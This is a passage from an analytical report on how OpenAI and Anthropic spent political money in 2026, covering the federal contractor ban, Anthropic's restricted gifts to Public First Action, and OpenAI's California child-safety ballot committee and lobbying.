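Another question is whether the subsidiary is separate enough from its parent. This is harder to judge from outside than the revenue condition, which OpenAI would easily meet because it earns billions of dollars from customers outside the federal government. Chevron's parent company generally sold nothing, whereas OpenAI's subsidiary presumably supplies models that the rest of the company builds. OpenAI (2025) also described its government work as a single initiative that brought together its existing efforts. This doesn't show that the two companies share managers, but an opponent would certainly ask whether they do.

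If the parent company negotiated the February deal directly, the ban would have covered the parent from the start of the talks. Those talks may or may not have begun by 12 February. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes language that the two sides added by 2 March, so the talks continued after the deal was announced. A gift from the parent in early March would therefore have been riskier than the same gift in January. If OpenAI Public Sector was the party throughout, the deal would have made little difference to the parent.

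Finally, OpenAI could argue that the Constitution doesn't allow the ban to cover gifts to super PACs. Wagner doesn't rule out that argument, but the company would have to make it in court against the FEC's settled view.

OpenAI Public Sector probably could not legally have given to a super PAC, but under the Chevron test its parent probably could have, unless the parent had or was negotiating a federal contract of its own. The risk of a fine was modest, but OpenAI was seeking more government work and would not have welcomed a public fight over whether it had tried to buy influence with a customer.

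None of this shows why OpenAI declined to give, and Lehane's reported reasons don't include the ban. Because of the ban, though, OpenAI may have given up less by declining than a company with no federal work would have. The ban is also relevant to Anthropic, which won its own Pentagon award in 2025.

### Following $20 million

A hypothetical company, Northlight, shows how the rules work together. It sells mapping software to the Army under a contract that runs until 2028, has no subsidiaries, and has $20 million to spend on politics.

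Northlight can't give any of the money to a Senate candidate, with or without the Army contract. Only the contract prevents it from giving to a super PAC or buying its own election advertisements. If it sent a super PAC the $20 million anyway, the super PAC would have to name it in a public filing, and a watchdog would probably complain. At the rates in Brown's review, Northlight would pay a fine of $1.8 million to $4.8 million and get at least some of its donation back. This estimate is rough because none of the gifts that led to fines in the review exceeded $1 million.

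Northlight could pay for an employee-funded PAC's office, lawyers and staff, but the money for candidates would have to come from its employees. Raising $20 million in a year would take 4,000 employees each giving the $5,000 maximum. The PAC would also struggle to give that much to candidates. If it gave the usual maximum to one candidate in every House race, for both the primary and the general election, it would spend only $4.35 million.

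A company could hide its political giving by routing the money through a nonprofit. Suppose Northlight gives $20 million to a 501(c)(4), which passes $12 million to a super PAC. The super PAC's filing would name only the nonprofit. The gift is illegal if Northlight meant it for elections. But if Northlight said only that it wanted to support "sensible technology policy", someone would have to prove its intent.

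Craig Holman of Public Citizen told the Washington Examiner (*New dark money network could exploit campaign finance loophole*) that earmarking a gift for a super PAC would still break the law, but the FEC tends to ignore it. None of his many complaints about indirect gifts by contractors had led to enforcement. Holman campaigns for stricter rules, but his account is consistent with how hard it is to investigate donors who don't have to be named.

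Northlight could lawfully spend the full $20 million on a California ballot measure, and voters could find its name in state filings. It could also spend the full amount lobbying Congress. Its lobbying reports would show the total spent and the subjects covered, but not what its lobbyists said in each meeting.

Northlight could also reorganise by moving the Army contract into a subsidiary with its own managers. If the parent earned the $20 million from other customers, it could probably give the whole sum to a super PAC. The Army would still be buying the same software, and the senators who oversee the Army's budget could still look up who had paid for the advertisements.

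## Anthropic's $20 million and whether it was the same kind of gift

When Lehane told OpenAI's staff that the company would not make donations like Anthropic's, nearly everyone assumed Anthropic's gift was election money. Two months later, Anthropic disclosed that the recipient could not use the gift to influence federal elections. The two companies' policies were therefore closer on paper than they had seemed in February. How close they were in practice depends on how effective such a restriction is.

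### What Anthropic announced

In its announcement of 12 February, Anthropic described Public First Action as a new bipartisan 501(c)(4) that would educate the public about AI, promote safeguards and help keep America ahead in the technology. It said the group would work with politicians of any party who shared four priorities:

- transparency rules that let the public see how the leading AI companies manage risks
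- a strong federal framework, with no preemption of state laws unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards
- export controls on AI chips
- targeted regulation of the most pressing dangers, which it named as AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks

Anthropic's main reason for the gift was the speed of AI progress. The company said it had redesigned a difficult hiring test for software engineers several times, because each new generation of AI models beat the latest version. It also cited a poll in which 69 per cent of Americans said the government was doing too little to regulate AI.

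The announcement contained nothing about keeping the money out of elections. It complained about the lack of efforts to “mobilize people and politicians,” which most readers would have taken to mean that Anthropic was paying for a rival campaign.

CNN and Semafor called the recipient of Anthropic's $20 million a super PAC, and the New York Times described it as “a new super PAC operation” (quoted in Political Wire, 2026). Rozen (2026) reported for Reuters that the company would spend the money “to back U.S. political candidates”.

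Public First Action encouraged this reading. Bloomberg reported that on the day of the gift, the nonprofit announced ads supporting Senator Marsha Blackburn, who was running for governor of Tennessee. Its Republican super PAC would run ads for Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, who was seeking re-election.

### When the restriction became public

The restriction came to light in mid-April. According to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*, an Anthropic spokesperson said the company had “restricted its donation from being used to influence federal elections”. Neither Anthropic nor Public First Action had disclosed this before Transformer asked Anthropic whether the gift complied with the federal contractor ban, which stops companies with federal contracts from funding federal campaigns.

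On 21 July, Anthropic announced a second gift of $20 million. It wrote that both gifts were solely for the group's public education and policy work, and the group could not use either to influence a federal, state or local election. Anthropic argued that the case for regulation had grown stronger since February, partly because its own Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities. It now thought transparency rules were not enough and wanted governments to be able to check companies' safety claims, fine them, and delay or block dangerous models.

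This time the press knew the gift's terms from the start. Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026) called Public First Action a “lobbying organization” and quoted the restriction.

The July wording is broader than April's, which mentioned only federal elections. The April version matches the contractor ban, since the Federal Election Commission (FEC) applies the ban only to federal races. Under the April wording, Anthropic's money could have paid for advertisements like the ones for Blackburn, who was running for a state office, but the July wording excludes them if they were meant to help her win. There is no public evidence of whose money paid for them, and the spokesperson in April may simply have been answering a question about federal law.

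None of the news reports quotes the gift agreement, so the public has only the word of the donor and the recipient on whether the restriction existed in February or Anthropic added it when the questions began. A spokesman for Public First Action confirmed the restriction in CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026).

The restriction was probably there from the beginning. Anthropic had held a Pentagon award worth up to $200 million since July 2025, so an unrestricted gift could have been illegal. Before the gift, the Washington Examiner had asked the company whether it would donate to Carson's planned network and had published an article on the legal risk. Competent lawyers would have written the restriction into the agreement.

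Anthropic still left a false impression uncorrected for two months, and Transformer argues that this helped Public First Action. A group with a rich AI company apparently behind its campaigns looked like a serious opponent for Leading the Future. That could attract other donors and reassure politicians that they wouldn't lose their seats for supporting regulation. If so, the gift affected the elections before anyone spent the money. The size of the effect is unclear, since no one has shown that a particular donor or politician acted because of the gift.

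### How a restricted gift can still help candidates

The restriction governs what Public First Action does with Anthropic's dollars. It doesn't govern what the group does with everyone else's. Critics can therefore argue that Anthropic helped to elect candidates anyway, in four steps:

1. Money is interchangeable. A dollar from Anthropic pays for the same poll or educational advertisement as a dollar from anyone else.
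2. Public First Action also pays for election work, using money from donors who set no such restriction.
3. Without Anthropic's gift, the group would have spent some of that unrestricted money on education.
4. With the gift, it can move that money to elections. The gift therefore increases election spending, even though none of Anthropic's dollars buys a campaign advertisement.

Few would dispute the first step, and there is good evidence for the second. Citation Needed's *Public First*, a compilation of federal filings, lists $5.5 million in transfers to the group's super PACs between 17 and 24 February, less than two weeks after the gift, and another $3 million on 16 April. The nonprofit also sent nearly $10 million in the second quarter to Jobs and Democracy, the network's Democratic super PAC, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

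The third step is less certain, but tax law supports it. Politics can't be a 501(c)(4)'s primary activity, and Transformer reports that people usually take this to mean that politics must make up less than half of its spending. So such a group can't spend all its unrestricted money on elections, even if every donor wants it to. It has to spend about as much on other work, and a gift for education can cover that part of the budget.

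An example with invented figures shows when a restriction matters. Suppose a nonprofit wants to spend as much on elections as the tax rule allows, roughly half its budget, and a company offers it $20 million. The table shows how much the group would spend on elections, depending on its funding from other donors and the company's terms.

| Money from other donors | No gift | $20 million, unrestricted | $20 million, for education only |
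|---|---|---|---|
| $30 million | $15 million | $25 million | $25 million |
| $5 million | $2.5 million | $12.5 million | $5 million |

In the first row, the restriction doesn't change how much the group spends on education or elections. The group has $50 million and must spend $25 million on education. The company's gift covers $20 million of that, other donors cover the remaining $5 million, and $25 million is left for elections. The gift adds $10 million to election spending, even though the company can truthfully say that none of its money went to candidates.

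In the second row, the group would like to spend $12.5 million on elections but has only $5 million that it may use for them, so the restriction keeps $7.5 million out of the campaign. Election spending is still twice what it would have been without the gift, because the group no longer needs to spend any of its other money on education.

The tax rule already requires such a group to spend half its budget on other work, so a donor's restriction adds no further limit once other donors have given at least as much.

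Public First Action is much closer to the first row. By the end of June it had raised more than $80 million, with $20 million from Anthropic and about $60 million from other donors. Even after Anthropic's second gift brought its total to $40 million, the other donors had given more. If those donors set no restrictions, Anthropic's terms probably had little effect on how much the group could spend on elections.

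That assumption is very uncertain, because Public First Action wouldn't tell Transformer what share of its money it could use for elections. Some of its other donors may be federal contractors with the same legal problem as Anthropic, or foundations that can't pay for campaigns. If most of the $60 million came with similar terms, the group would be closer to the second row.

### What Anthropic's defenders can answer

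Anthropic's defenders have a good reply to the fourth step, which assumes that the nonprofit needed the money Anthropic's gift freed. By the end of June the nonprofit had passed about $18.5 million to its super PACs, less than a third of what other donors had given it. Without Anthropic's gift, it could have made the same transfers, stayed well under the tax limit and had more than $41 million left for other work. So the gift may have paid for education that wouldn't otherwise have happened, and added little or nothing to election spending.

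This reply relies on the same figures as the criticism. If other donors gave plenty of unrestricted money, Anthropic's restriction had little effect on candidates, but they also didn't need Anthropic's help. If unrestricted money was scarce, the gift freed more of it, but the restriction also limited election spending more. Critics can't fairly say both that the restriction had no effect and that the gift was essential to the campaign.

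The figures could be different for the second gift. Carson, one of the group's leaders, told CNBC in July that it planned to spend in 50 to 60 races, up from 11 at that point. A group expanding that quickly might well have needed the extra room in its budget.

The argument that money is interchangeable also applies to many donors besides Anthropic. Someone who pays for a trade union's safety courses, or for roof repairs at an environmental group that endorses candidates, frees that organization's money for campaigning, but few people would call them an election donor. Anthropic's gift differs because Public First Action exists partly to influence elections, and Anthropic knew this when it gave. An informed donor bears some responsibility for the predictable effects of a gift, but less than one who pays for the advertisements directly.

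If Anthropic's terms allow advertisements that praise candidates, its money can also help them without being moved around. Transformer describes a Public First Action advertisement which told viewers that “New Jersey needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer” and asked them to call him and urge him to stand firm on AI safeguards. Because the advertisement didn't tell anyone how to vote, it might not count as political activity under tax law, but most viewers would still have come away with a better opinion of a politician who needed their votes.

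Transformer drew a different conclusion from the restriction, suggesting in April that Public First Action might be a “paper tiger” without Anthropic's money for campaigns. At the time, the group's super PACs had disclosed only $3.48 million in spending. The later transfers show that Transformer underestimated the group, which found millions for elections from other sources.

### The contractor ban and the charge of regulatory capture

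The Washington Examiner warned that Anthropic could get around the federal contractor ban by sending money to super PACs through Carson's nonprofit, a more serious possibility than interchangeable money. When the newspaper asked, neither Carson nor a spokesperson for his group would rule out taking Anthropic's money.

The Examiner cited Koch Industries as a precedent. Koch's subsidiary Georgia-Pacific sold the Pentagon toilet paper under contracts worth more than $50 million while Koch, according to the newspaper, put $274 million into the 2012 elections through groups that don't name their donors. Two of the groups later paid $190,000 in fines for reporting failures, which shows how little such groups risk by not disclosing enough. The comparison is imperfect, because under the test the FEC later applied to Chevron, a parent company may give even when its subsidiary can't.

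Unlike in the arrangement the Examiner feared, Anthropic announced its gift and barred the recipient from using it in federal elections. If Public First Action keeps to those terms, Anthropic's money never reaches a super PAC. The ban applies to contributions for a "political purpose or use", and it would be hard to prove that a gift for public education had such a purpose merely because it freed up other money. But outsiders can't check the nonprofit's accounts to confirm that it keeps to the terms, though no report has shown that it broke them.

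Perplexity, an AI company that also works for the federal government, gave more directly to the other side. It gave $100,000 to Leading the Future through a legally separate entity called Perplex AI, according to Transformer.

If Anthropic's restriction kept its money out of the $5.5 million that reached the super PACs in February, all of that sum came from donors whose names the public doesn't know. Public First Action wants AI companies to be more open, so it is fair to criticise the group for this. It declined to answer when Transformer asked about its donors.

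Other critics have paid less attention to the gift's terms. In September, two months after Anthropic stated them publicly, Campaign Legal Center still included the company among AI donors making “an open effort to elect candidates”. The Center could defend this by pointing to the gift's effects, but it should have mentioned the restriction.

David Sacks's accusation of regulatory capture is about Anthropic's motives rather than its methods. He made it on 14 October 2025 (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*), four months before CNN quoted it in its story about the gift, so he was not responding to the donation. Sacks also blamed Anthropic for a “state regulatory frenzy”, which he said was harming start-ups. According to Gizmodo, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark replied that working with start-ups had shaped the company's views and persuaded it of the importance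 of a federal standard.

Anthropic answers that good regulation would mean more scrutiny of companies like itself. That is true of the rules it proposes, but it doesn't refute Sacks, because regulation can still help a large company if it burdens smaller rivals more. Anthropic's stronger point is that its transparency rules would exempt most start-ups.

A rival trying to catch up with Anthropic would still have to meet the rules as its models improved, and the tougher measures Anthropic proposed in July would probably cost it more. But those measures would also let a government block Anthropic's own models. A company that cared only about keeping out competitors would be unlikely to ask for that. The gift shows that Anthropic was willing to pay to promote its policies, but it is consistent with both Sacks's and Anthropic's explanations of why.

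### The money around the gift

Public First Action's finances are known mostly from its own statements. Carson told Axios in April that it had more than $50 million on hand. By 30 June it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*. The group attributed the surge in fundraising to a backlash against the industry's super PACs. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that Anthropic had given nothing since February.

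Citation Needed describes the network as “funded chiefly” by Anthropic, which is true only in the sense that Anthropic is its largest identified donor. The company had provided at most a quarter of the network's money by the end of June, and at most 40 per cent after its second gift.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately donated $1 million on 4 May to Public First, the network's bipartisan super PAC, with no such restriction. Five other Anthropic employees gave another $2.15 million in June. Together, these donations made up more than 90% of what the super PAC raised that quarter, according to its federal filing, *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026).

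The filing also shows where most of Amodei's donation went. Public First began the quarter with about $446,000. By 3 June it had received almost nothing except his $1 million and had sent $1.3 million to Jobs and Democracy, so at least $850,000 of that must have been Amodei's. Jobs and Democracy was spending heavily at the time to elect Alex Bores, the New York candidate whom Leading the Future opposed. Amodei's own money therefore helped fund the kind of spending that Anthropic had said its company money couldn't fund.

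Anthropic employees also gave directly to Bores. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, counted 45 who gave his campaign a total of $254,000.

Anthropic also set up an employee-funded PAC, which OpenAI had not done. It registered the committee, AnthroPAC, on 3 April, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026). The PAC plans to support candidates of both parties. Anthropic's treasurer signed the registration, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic files to create PAC aiming to back candidates from both parties*.

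### How similar the donations were

CNN reported that OpenAI would not make “similar donations.” If that means company money for electing candidates, the contrast with Anthropic was largely mistaken, because under the terms Anthropic later described, neither company was paying for federal campaigns. Lehane may not have known about this restriction in February, since Anthropic had not made it public.

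If it means large gifts to outside political groups, the contrast was real, because Anthropic gave $20 million to an organisation it didn't run and OpenAI declined to do the same. Lehane's reference to 501(c)(4) nonprofits fits this reading, and so does his stated reason, control over political spending. A restriction gives the donor some control by ruling out certain uses of the money. But Public First Action still chose the message, the timing and the politicians it praised, and it could use other donors' money for campaigns Anthropic couldn't veto.

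## The argument from control, and the committee OpenAI paid for in California

Chris Lehane told CNN that OpenAI wanted to control its political spending, so it didn't give money to PACs or 501(c)(4) nonprofits. By then, OpenAI's lawyers had set up a political committee in California, and the company gave it $10 million. The committee backed a proposed ballot measure on children and chatbots and supported no candidate, so it doesn't contradict what Lehane said. It shows how OpenAI spent political money when it had most of the control it wanted.

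### Lehane's argument in steps

Lehane gave his reasons only briefly. Put together from Gold's report of the interview and OpenAI's June statement, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. A company that gives to a super PAC or a 501(c)(4) nonprofit gives up control of the money.
2. A company should control political spending that is meant to benefit it.
3. AI policy should stand above party politics, and these groups spend much of their money on getting candidates elected.
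4. OpenAI should therefore not give to them, and should argue for its policies in its own name.

Lehane may not have meant his remark about party politics as a reason for the refusal. He made it in the same interview, but Gold reports it separately. The argument is weaker without it, as explained below.

A donor legally gives up control, but in practice large donors can keep a good deal of influence. They can attach terms, as Anthropic did when it barred Public First Action from spending its gift on elections. They can also pay in instalments and stop if they object to how the money is used. For example, a supermarket chain that promises a group $8 million can send $2 million a quarter and stop when it dislikes an advertisement. Some donors talk to the people in charge, and the head of Build American AI wrote that his corporate funders “all have a say”. A company could even pick a super PAC's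 managers and be its only donor, in which case it would give up very little control.

A donor still can't take back an advertisement that has already run, and a small donor among many has hardly any influence. Concern about control is therefore a fair reason not to join somebody else's network, but a poor reason to avoid super PACs altogether.

Wanting control could also be a reason to spend more. A company that isn't a federal contractor may buy its own advertisements for or against a candidate and choose every word. If OpenAI cared only about control, it could have done that. The remark about party politics matters because it offers a further reason for staying out of candidate elections.

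If a company should control spending meant to benefit it, as Lehane argues, then OpenAI should be uneasy about Leading the Future. The network campaigns for a light federal framework that would probably suit OpenAI, and OpenAI says it doesn't direct the network. OpenAI can't easily stop its president from spending his own money, but it could have disowned the network's advertisements when it disagreed with them.

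Both networks support Democrats and Republicans, so a donor to either wouldn't be choosing a party. But the donor would be taking sides in particular races, and the politicians it opposed might win. OpenAI needs votes from both parties for the federal law it wants, so it has a good reason to avoid making enemies this way. That reason applies less to a gift that can pay only for public education, and hardly at all to a ballot measure, where voters decide on a proposed law.

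Lehane's argument is therefore a decent one against giving unrestricted money to Leading the Future or Public First Action. It is weaker against a restricted gift like Anthropic's, unless OpenAI also wanted to choose the message and timing itself, which may well be what Lehane meant by control.

### Other possible explanations

Companies tend to give the most presentable of their reasons, and OpenAI had several others available.

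The federal contractor ban is one possible explanation, because even a gift from OpenAI's parent company would have carried some legal risk. OpenAI paid for a state ballot measure, which the ban doesn't cover, and stayed out of federal races. That fits this explanation, but a company that cared only about control might have done the same. Anthropic also had a Pentagon award and still found a way to fund a nonprofit, so the ban can't fully explain why OpenAI also refused to give to nonprofits.

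A planned stock-market listing is another possible explanation, though there is no public evidence that OpenAI's executives connected it to the decision on super PACs. Gold reported in February that OpenAI was considering a listing that year, and a company about to sell shares to the public might want to avoid a political fight. However, Anthropic was reportedly considering a listing too, and it gave $20 million.

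OpenAI may also have been worried about its staff. Lehane announced the decision in a memo to employees, which suggests that he expected questions from them. At a tense meeting three months later, employees pressed him about Leading the Future. The meeting shows that staff cared about political money, but it doesn't show that they influenced the February decision.

Finally, OpenAI may have seen no need to give because people close to it already were. By Gold's count, Brockman and several of OpenAI's largest investors had together given Leading the Future more than $100 million. Another $20 million from the company would have increased that by less than a fifth, and OpenAI could no longer have said that it didn't fund super PACs. This explanation is the least flattering and is plausible, but the evidence is circumstantial, and no message has surfaced in which an OpenAI executive reasons this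 way.

Several of these explanations could be true at once. The argument from control has the advantage that Lehane gave it himself and OpenAI's spending in California was broadly in line with it.

### Rival measures on children and chatbots

In October 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have restricted children's use of chatbots. One of its sponsors was Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that publishes ratings and research for parents. Lobbyists for OpenAI and other technology groups had opposed the bill, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. To bypass the governor, Common Sense then proposed a ballot measure with similar provisions.

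OpenAI responded with its own measure, which Thomas Hiltachk filed on the company's behalf on 5 December 2025, according to Ballotpedia's *California AI Companion Chatbot Regulations Initiative (2026)*. The measure closely followed SB 243, which Newsom had signed that October. That law requires chatbot companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind people that they are talking to an AI.

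OpenAI's measure would have asked voters to approve something that is already law, but it could have defeated the stricter measure even if voters had approved both. The news site CalMatters reported that under the terms of both measures, whichever received more "yes" votes would prevail.

OpenAI's measure could also have made the existing rules harder to strengthen, because the California Legislature generally needs a two-thirds vote to change a law that voters have passed. Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote SB 243, described it as only a first step. In a press release, his office called OpenAI's measure "deceptive" and accused Silicon Valley of trying to "freeze" future safety rules. The accusation is plausible, since OpenAI would have gained little else from having voters approve rules that already bound it.

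OpenAI had other reasons to prepare for a ballot measure campaign. According to CalMatters, one proposed initiative would have let a state commission slow or stop the development of AI models that it considered catastrophically dangerous. Two others targeted nonprofits that become for-profit companies, as OpenAI planned to do.

On 9 January 2026 OpenAI and Common Sense Media dropped their rival measures and announced a joint one, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Common Sense Media (2026) said it had written the text and welcomed OpenAI's “full support”. The measure required companies to estimate users' ages, give parents controls and submit to independent audits. It also banned advertising aimed at children and prohibited chatbots from simulating romance with them.

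Both partners compromised. OpenAI accepted requirements that went far beyond existing law, and Common Sense dropped its proposed bans on smartphones in schools and on minors using chatbots capable of sexually explicit conversation.

Lehane was frank with KQED about what OpenAI hoped to gain. He said that Common Sense had credibility with voters, lawmakers and parents, and that building trust was important for “the societal license to be able to operate”. OpenAI needed that trust, as the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025, were suing it, alleging that ChatGPT had coached him.

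The merged measure kept the official number of OpenAI's December filing, 25-0036. California cleared it for signature gathering on 10 February 2026, according to Ballotpedia, whose timeline mistakenly gives the year as 2025. OpenAI could then start collecting the 546,651 signatures it needed to put the measure before California's voters. Two days later, Lehane told staff in his memo that the company wouldn't be making donations like Anthropic's.

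### Where the $10 million went

Three OpenAI lawyers formed the committee on 8 January, the day before the merger became public. The San Francisco Standard, a local news site, revealed this on 1 April, and Mysterium VPN, which sells privacy software, summarised the article on its blog. OpenAI pledged $10 million to the effort.

State records show that OpenAI followed through on the pledge. California's Fair Political Practices Commission (FPPC) publishes the largest donors to ballot measure committees, and its *November 2026 Pending & Circulating Ballot* lists a $10,000,000 contribution from OpenAI OpCo, LLC in support of measure 25-0036. It lists no other donor. The FPPC leaves out anyone who gave $10,000 or less, so there may have been a few small donors, but they would have added almost nothing to the total.

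The recipient was very probably the committee behind the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition, because the donor, the sum and the measure all match. The FPPC gives only a total, so the date of payment is less clear. OpenAI presumably paid nothing before its lawyers formed the committee on 8 January. By 1 April the Standard was describing the coalition as entirely funded by OpenAI, so at least some of the money had probably arrived by then. It is also unclear how much of the $10 million the committee spent.

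This donation was large for OpenAI but ordinary for California. A union supporting a measure on home loans for University of California staff put in more than $14 million through its committees. In 2020, Uber, Lyft and other companies spent $200 million on a successful measure that exempted them from treating their drivers as employees.

### What the child-safety groups knew

Groups that campaign on technology and children's safety quickly opposed the merged measure. In February, they sent a letter to four leading state legislators, warning that the measure would “exempt AI companies” from protections already in California law. Common Cause (2026), which campaigns for accountable government, published the letter.

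In the letter, critics objected mainly to how the measure defined harm. LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* explains that the measure focused on “severe harms”, which the critics thought would leave out much of the emotional distress a chatbot can cause. Suppose a 13-year-old becomes so attached to a chatbot that she stops seeing her friends, but never hurts herself. The critics feared that a company could say she had suffered no harm that the measure covered.

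John Bennett, whose group helped organise the letter, also objected that Common Sense had negotiated with OpenAI without its usual allies. He found its tactics puzzling, because campaigners normally start with a very strong proposal and then bargain it down in the Legislature. Common Sense replied that the measure would still be the strongest law of its kind in the country.

Common Sense met its critics in February. The partners then put the measure on hold and tried to get a law through the Legislature instead. But in March EPIC (2026), a privacy group, reported that it and others had asked OpenAI to withdraw the measure completely. EPIC argued that the measure would limit families' ability to sue and let companies write the rules for harms they had caused.

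EPIC published its account on 17 March, the day the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition launched publicly. The coalition asked child-safety organisations to endorse a list of policy priorities, which the Standard found vague but not very controversial. Several of the organisations told the Standard they hadn't known how deeply OpenAI was involved. At least two left the coalition after finding out.

They could easily have missed it. According to Mysterium VPN's summary, neither the coalition's homepage nor its page about members mentioned OpenAI. Emails sent to child-safety groups in February, before the coalition's debut, described the ballot measure as “sponsored by Common Sense”, which was true but left out OpenAI's funding.

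One nonprofit leader told the Standard that the discovery left “a very grimy feeling”, according to Gizmodo, which quoted the remarks. The leader also called the emails “pretty misleading” but did not accuse anyone of outright lying. At least one headline left out that qualification. Gizmodo asked OpenAI about its role but had received no answer when it published its story.

Futurism, another technology site, called the coalition a front group. This is partly unfair, because OpenAI does not appear to have been trying to hide its involvement. It had announced the ballot measure jointly with Common Sense in January, and state filings named it as the donor. NBC Bay Area also reported on OpenAI's link with the coalition, according to the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *OpenAI Joins Coalition to Help Keep Kids Safe When Using Artificial Intelligence*.

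But someone at a small charity who receives an email asking for an endorsement will usually look at the email and perhaps the website before she searches California filings. If both talk about parents and children, and neither mentions the technology company that pays for everything, she will get the wrong idea about who is asking. The coalition could have prevented this by adding a line to each that named the company.

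Gizmodo also suggested a financial motive. The measure would have required companies to estimate users' ages, and Altman is involved with a company that verifies ages. This doesn't seem very likely to be the main reason, because OpenAI had developed its own way of predicting users' ages and didn't need to buy one. A simpler explanation is that OpenAI preferred rules that matched what ChatGPT already did.

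### From the ballot to a law

The ballot measure never qualified for the November election, but many of its ideas became law. In late March, Padilla and Assemblymembers Rebecca Bauer-Kahan and Buffy Wicks proposed new legislation on chatbots and children. The founder of Common Sense Media praised the three lawmakers in the group's *Statement on New Legislation in California to Protect Kids from Unsafe AI* (2026). They carried the bill, SB 1119, through the Legislature.

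OpenAI supported the measure openly. In a letter to Newsom on 28 August, OpenAI (2026) claimed “leadership on the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act” as part of its record on children's safety. Three days later it published *OpenAI supports California’s bill to advance youth AI safety*, a post by its vice president for global policy (O’Leary, 2026). By then the company was eager to take credit for a measure that had been attributed to Common Sense in the February emails.

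Newsom signed the bill on 10 September. The table compares it with the ballot measures that came before it.

| Proposal | Main contents | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Common Sense's first measure, autumn 2025 | New limits on which chatbots children could use, and a ban on smartphones in schools | Common Sense dropped it in the merger |
| OpenAI's first measure, December 2025 | Procedures for suicidal users and reminders that the chatbot isn't human, much as in existing law | OpenAI replaced it with the merged measure |
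| Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, January 2026 | Age estimates, parental controls, independent audits, limits on advertising and emotional manipulation | The partners shelved it |
| SB 1119, September 2026 | Age checks, parental tools, audits and limits on advertising, along with time limits for minors and alerts to parents about self-harm | Newsom signed it |

The law is stricter than the ballot measure in some respects. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that the law limits how long minors may use chatbots, and that companies could face legal liability if they fail to act on a threat of self-harm. If OpenAI's main aim was to avoid tougher rules, its spending didn't achieve that.

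OpenAI did get some of what it wanted. In its letter, the company praised lawmakers for preserving ChatGPT's ability to remember earlier conversations with teenagers, and for recognising that “AI is not social media”. OpenAI had good reason to want that distinction. On the day Newsom signed SB 1119, he also signed a much harsher law that makes social media platforms either remove “addictive” features for users under 16 or keep those users off altogether.

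The letter also cited ChatGPT for Teens, a version with extra protections, as proof that OpenAI was already doing what the bill required. A month after the signing, a watchdog group said that some of those protections didn't work as intended and that the product posed an "unacceptable risk" to children, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026).

No one can say how much the $10 million contributed to the result. The threat of a ballot measure can push legislators to act, and both partners had said they were willing to pursue either a ballot measure or legislation. But Padilla and Bauer-Kahan were already working on chatbot rules and had said in January that the Legislature should handle the issue.

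### Measured against OpenAI's own words

The California committee was an acceptable way to spend money by the reasoning Lehane gave in February. It favored neither party, and OpenAI had much more say over it than it would have had over Leading the Future. OpenAI shared some of that control with Common Sense, which wrote the text and could hardly have stayed on if OpenAI had ignored its views. But OpenAI had chosen its partner, and the committee would barely have existed without OpenAI's money.

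Lehane's wording fits less well, because CNN paraphrased him as saying that OpenAI was not contributing to "political action committees", and the press has often called the California committee a PAC. He was almost certainly talking about groups that spend money on candidates, but an employee who took the phrase literally would have been wrong about where the company's money was going.

The June statement's claim that OpenAI made no donations to “campaigns” is true only if the word excludes ballot measures, and most people would call an effort to pass a ballot measure a campaign. OpenAI could add that its measure never reached the voters, and that the coalition had turned to persuading legislators by the time of the statement. Still, the statement could have mentioned the committee in a single sentence, and OpenAI had embarrassed itself over the committee only two months earlier.

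The coalition did worst on honesty about whom it represented, which OpenAI asked of political groups in the same statement. The coalition's website and the February emails fell well short. OpenAI published the standard only afterward, so it hadn't broken its own rule, but it was asking others to do what a group it paid for had failed to do that spring.

The case also shows a drawback of control that Lehane didn't mention. When an advertisement from Leading the Future misleads people, the group's donors can say they didn't write it. OpenAI can't so easily say that about a committee that its lawyers founded and of which it was the only significant donor. Even if Common Sense or an outside consultant wrote the emails, OpenAI could have insisted that the emails name the company.

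### Lobbying

OpenAI has even more control over its lobbying, because its own staff and the firms it hires speak to officials on its behalf. It spent $1 million on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, a company record for a quarter, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). It broke that record in the second quarter by spending $1.2 million, according to Quartz (2026).

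OpenAI spent $2.22 million in the first half of 2026, nearly double the total for the same period a year earlier, so it must have spent a little over $1.1 million in the first half of 2025. The first quarter of 2026 was a record, so no quarter of 2025 can have reached $1 million. OpenAI's spending for all of 2025 therefore can't have been much above $3 million.

That is small for a company of its importance. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* reports that Amazon spent $17.89 million on lobbying in 2025, Alphabet $13.10 million and Microsoft $9.36 million. It also reports that Meta set aside $65 million to elect state officials friendly to AI, the kind of spending OpenAI said it was avoiding.

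Spending rose again in the third quarter of 2026. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), an investigation by a watchdog that monitors the federal government, found that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying, 22 per cent more than in the second quarter. If OpenAI's share stayed the same, it spent roughly $1.5 million, which would bring its total for the first nine months to about $3.7 million.

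Even on that estimate, OpenAI gave the California committee more than twice what it spent on lobbying the federal government in those nine months. This was its largest known political payment of the year, and the measure it funded never appeared on a ballot.

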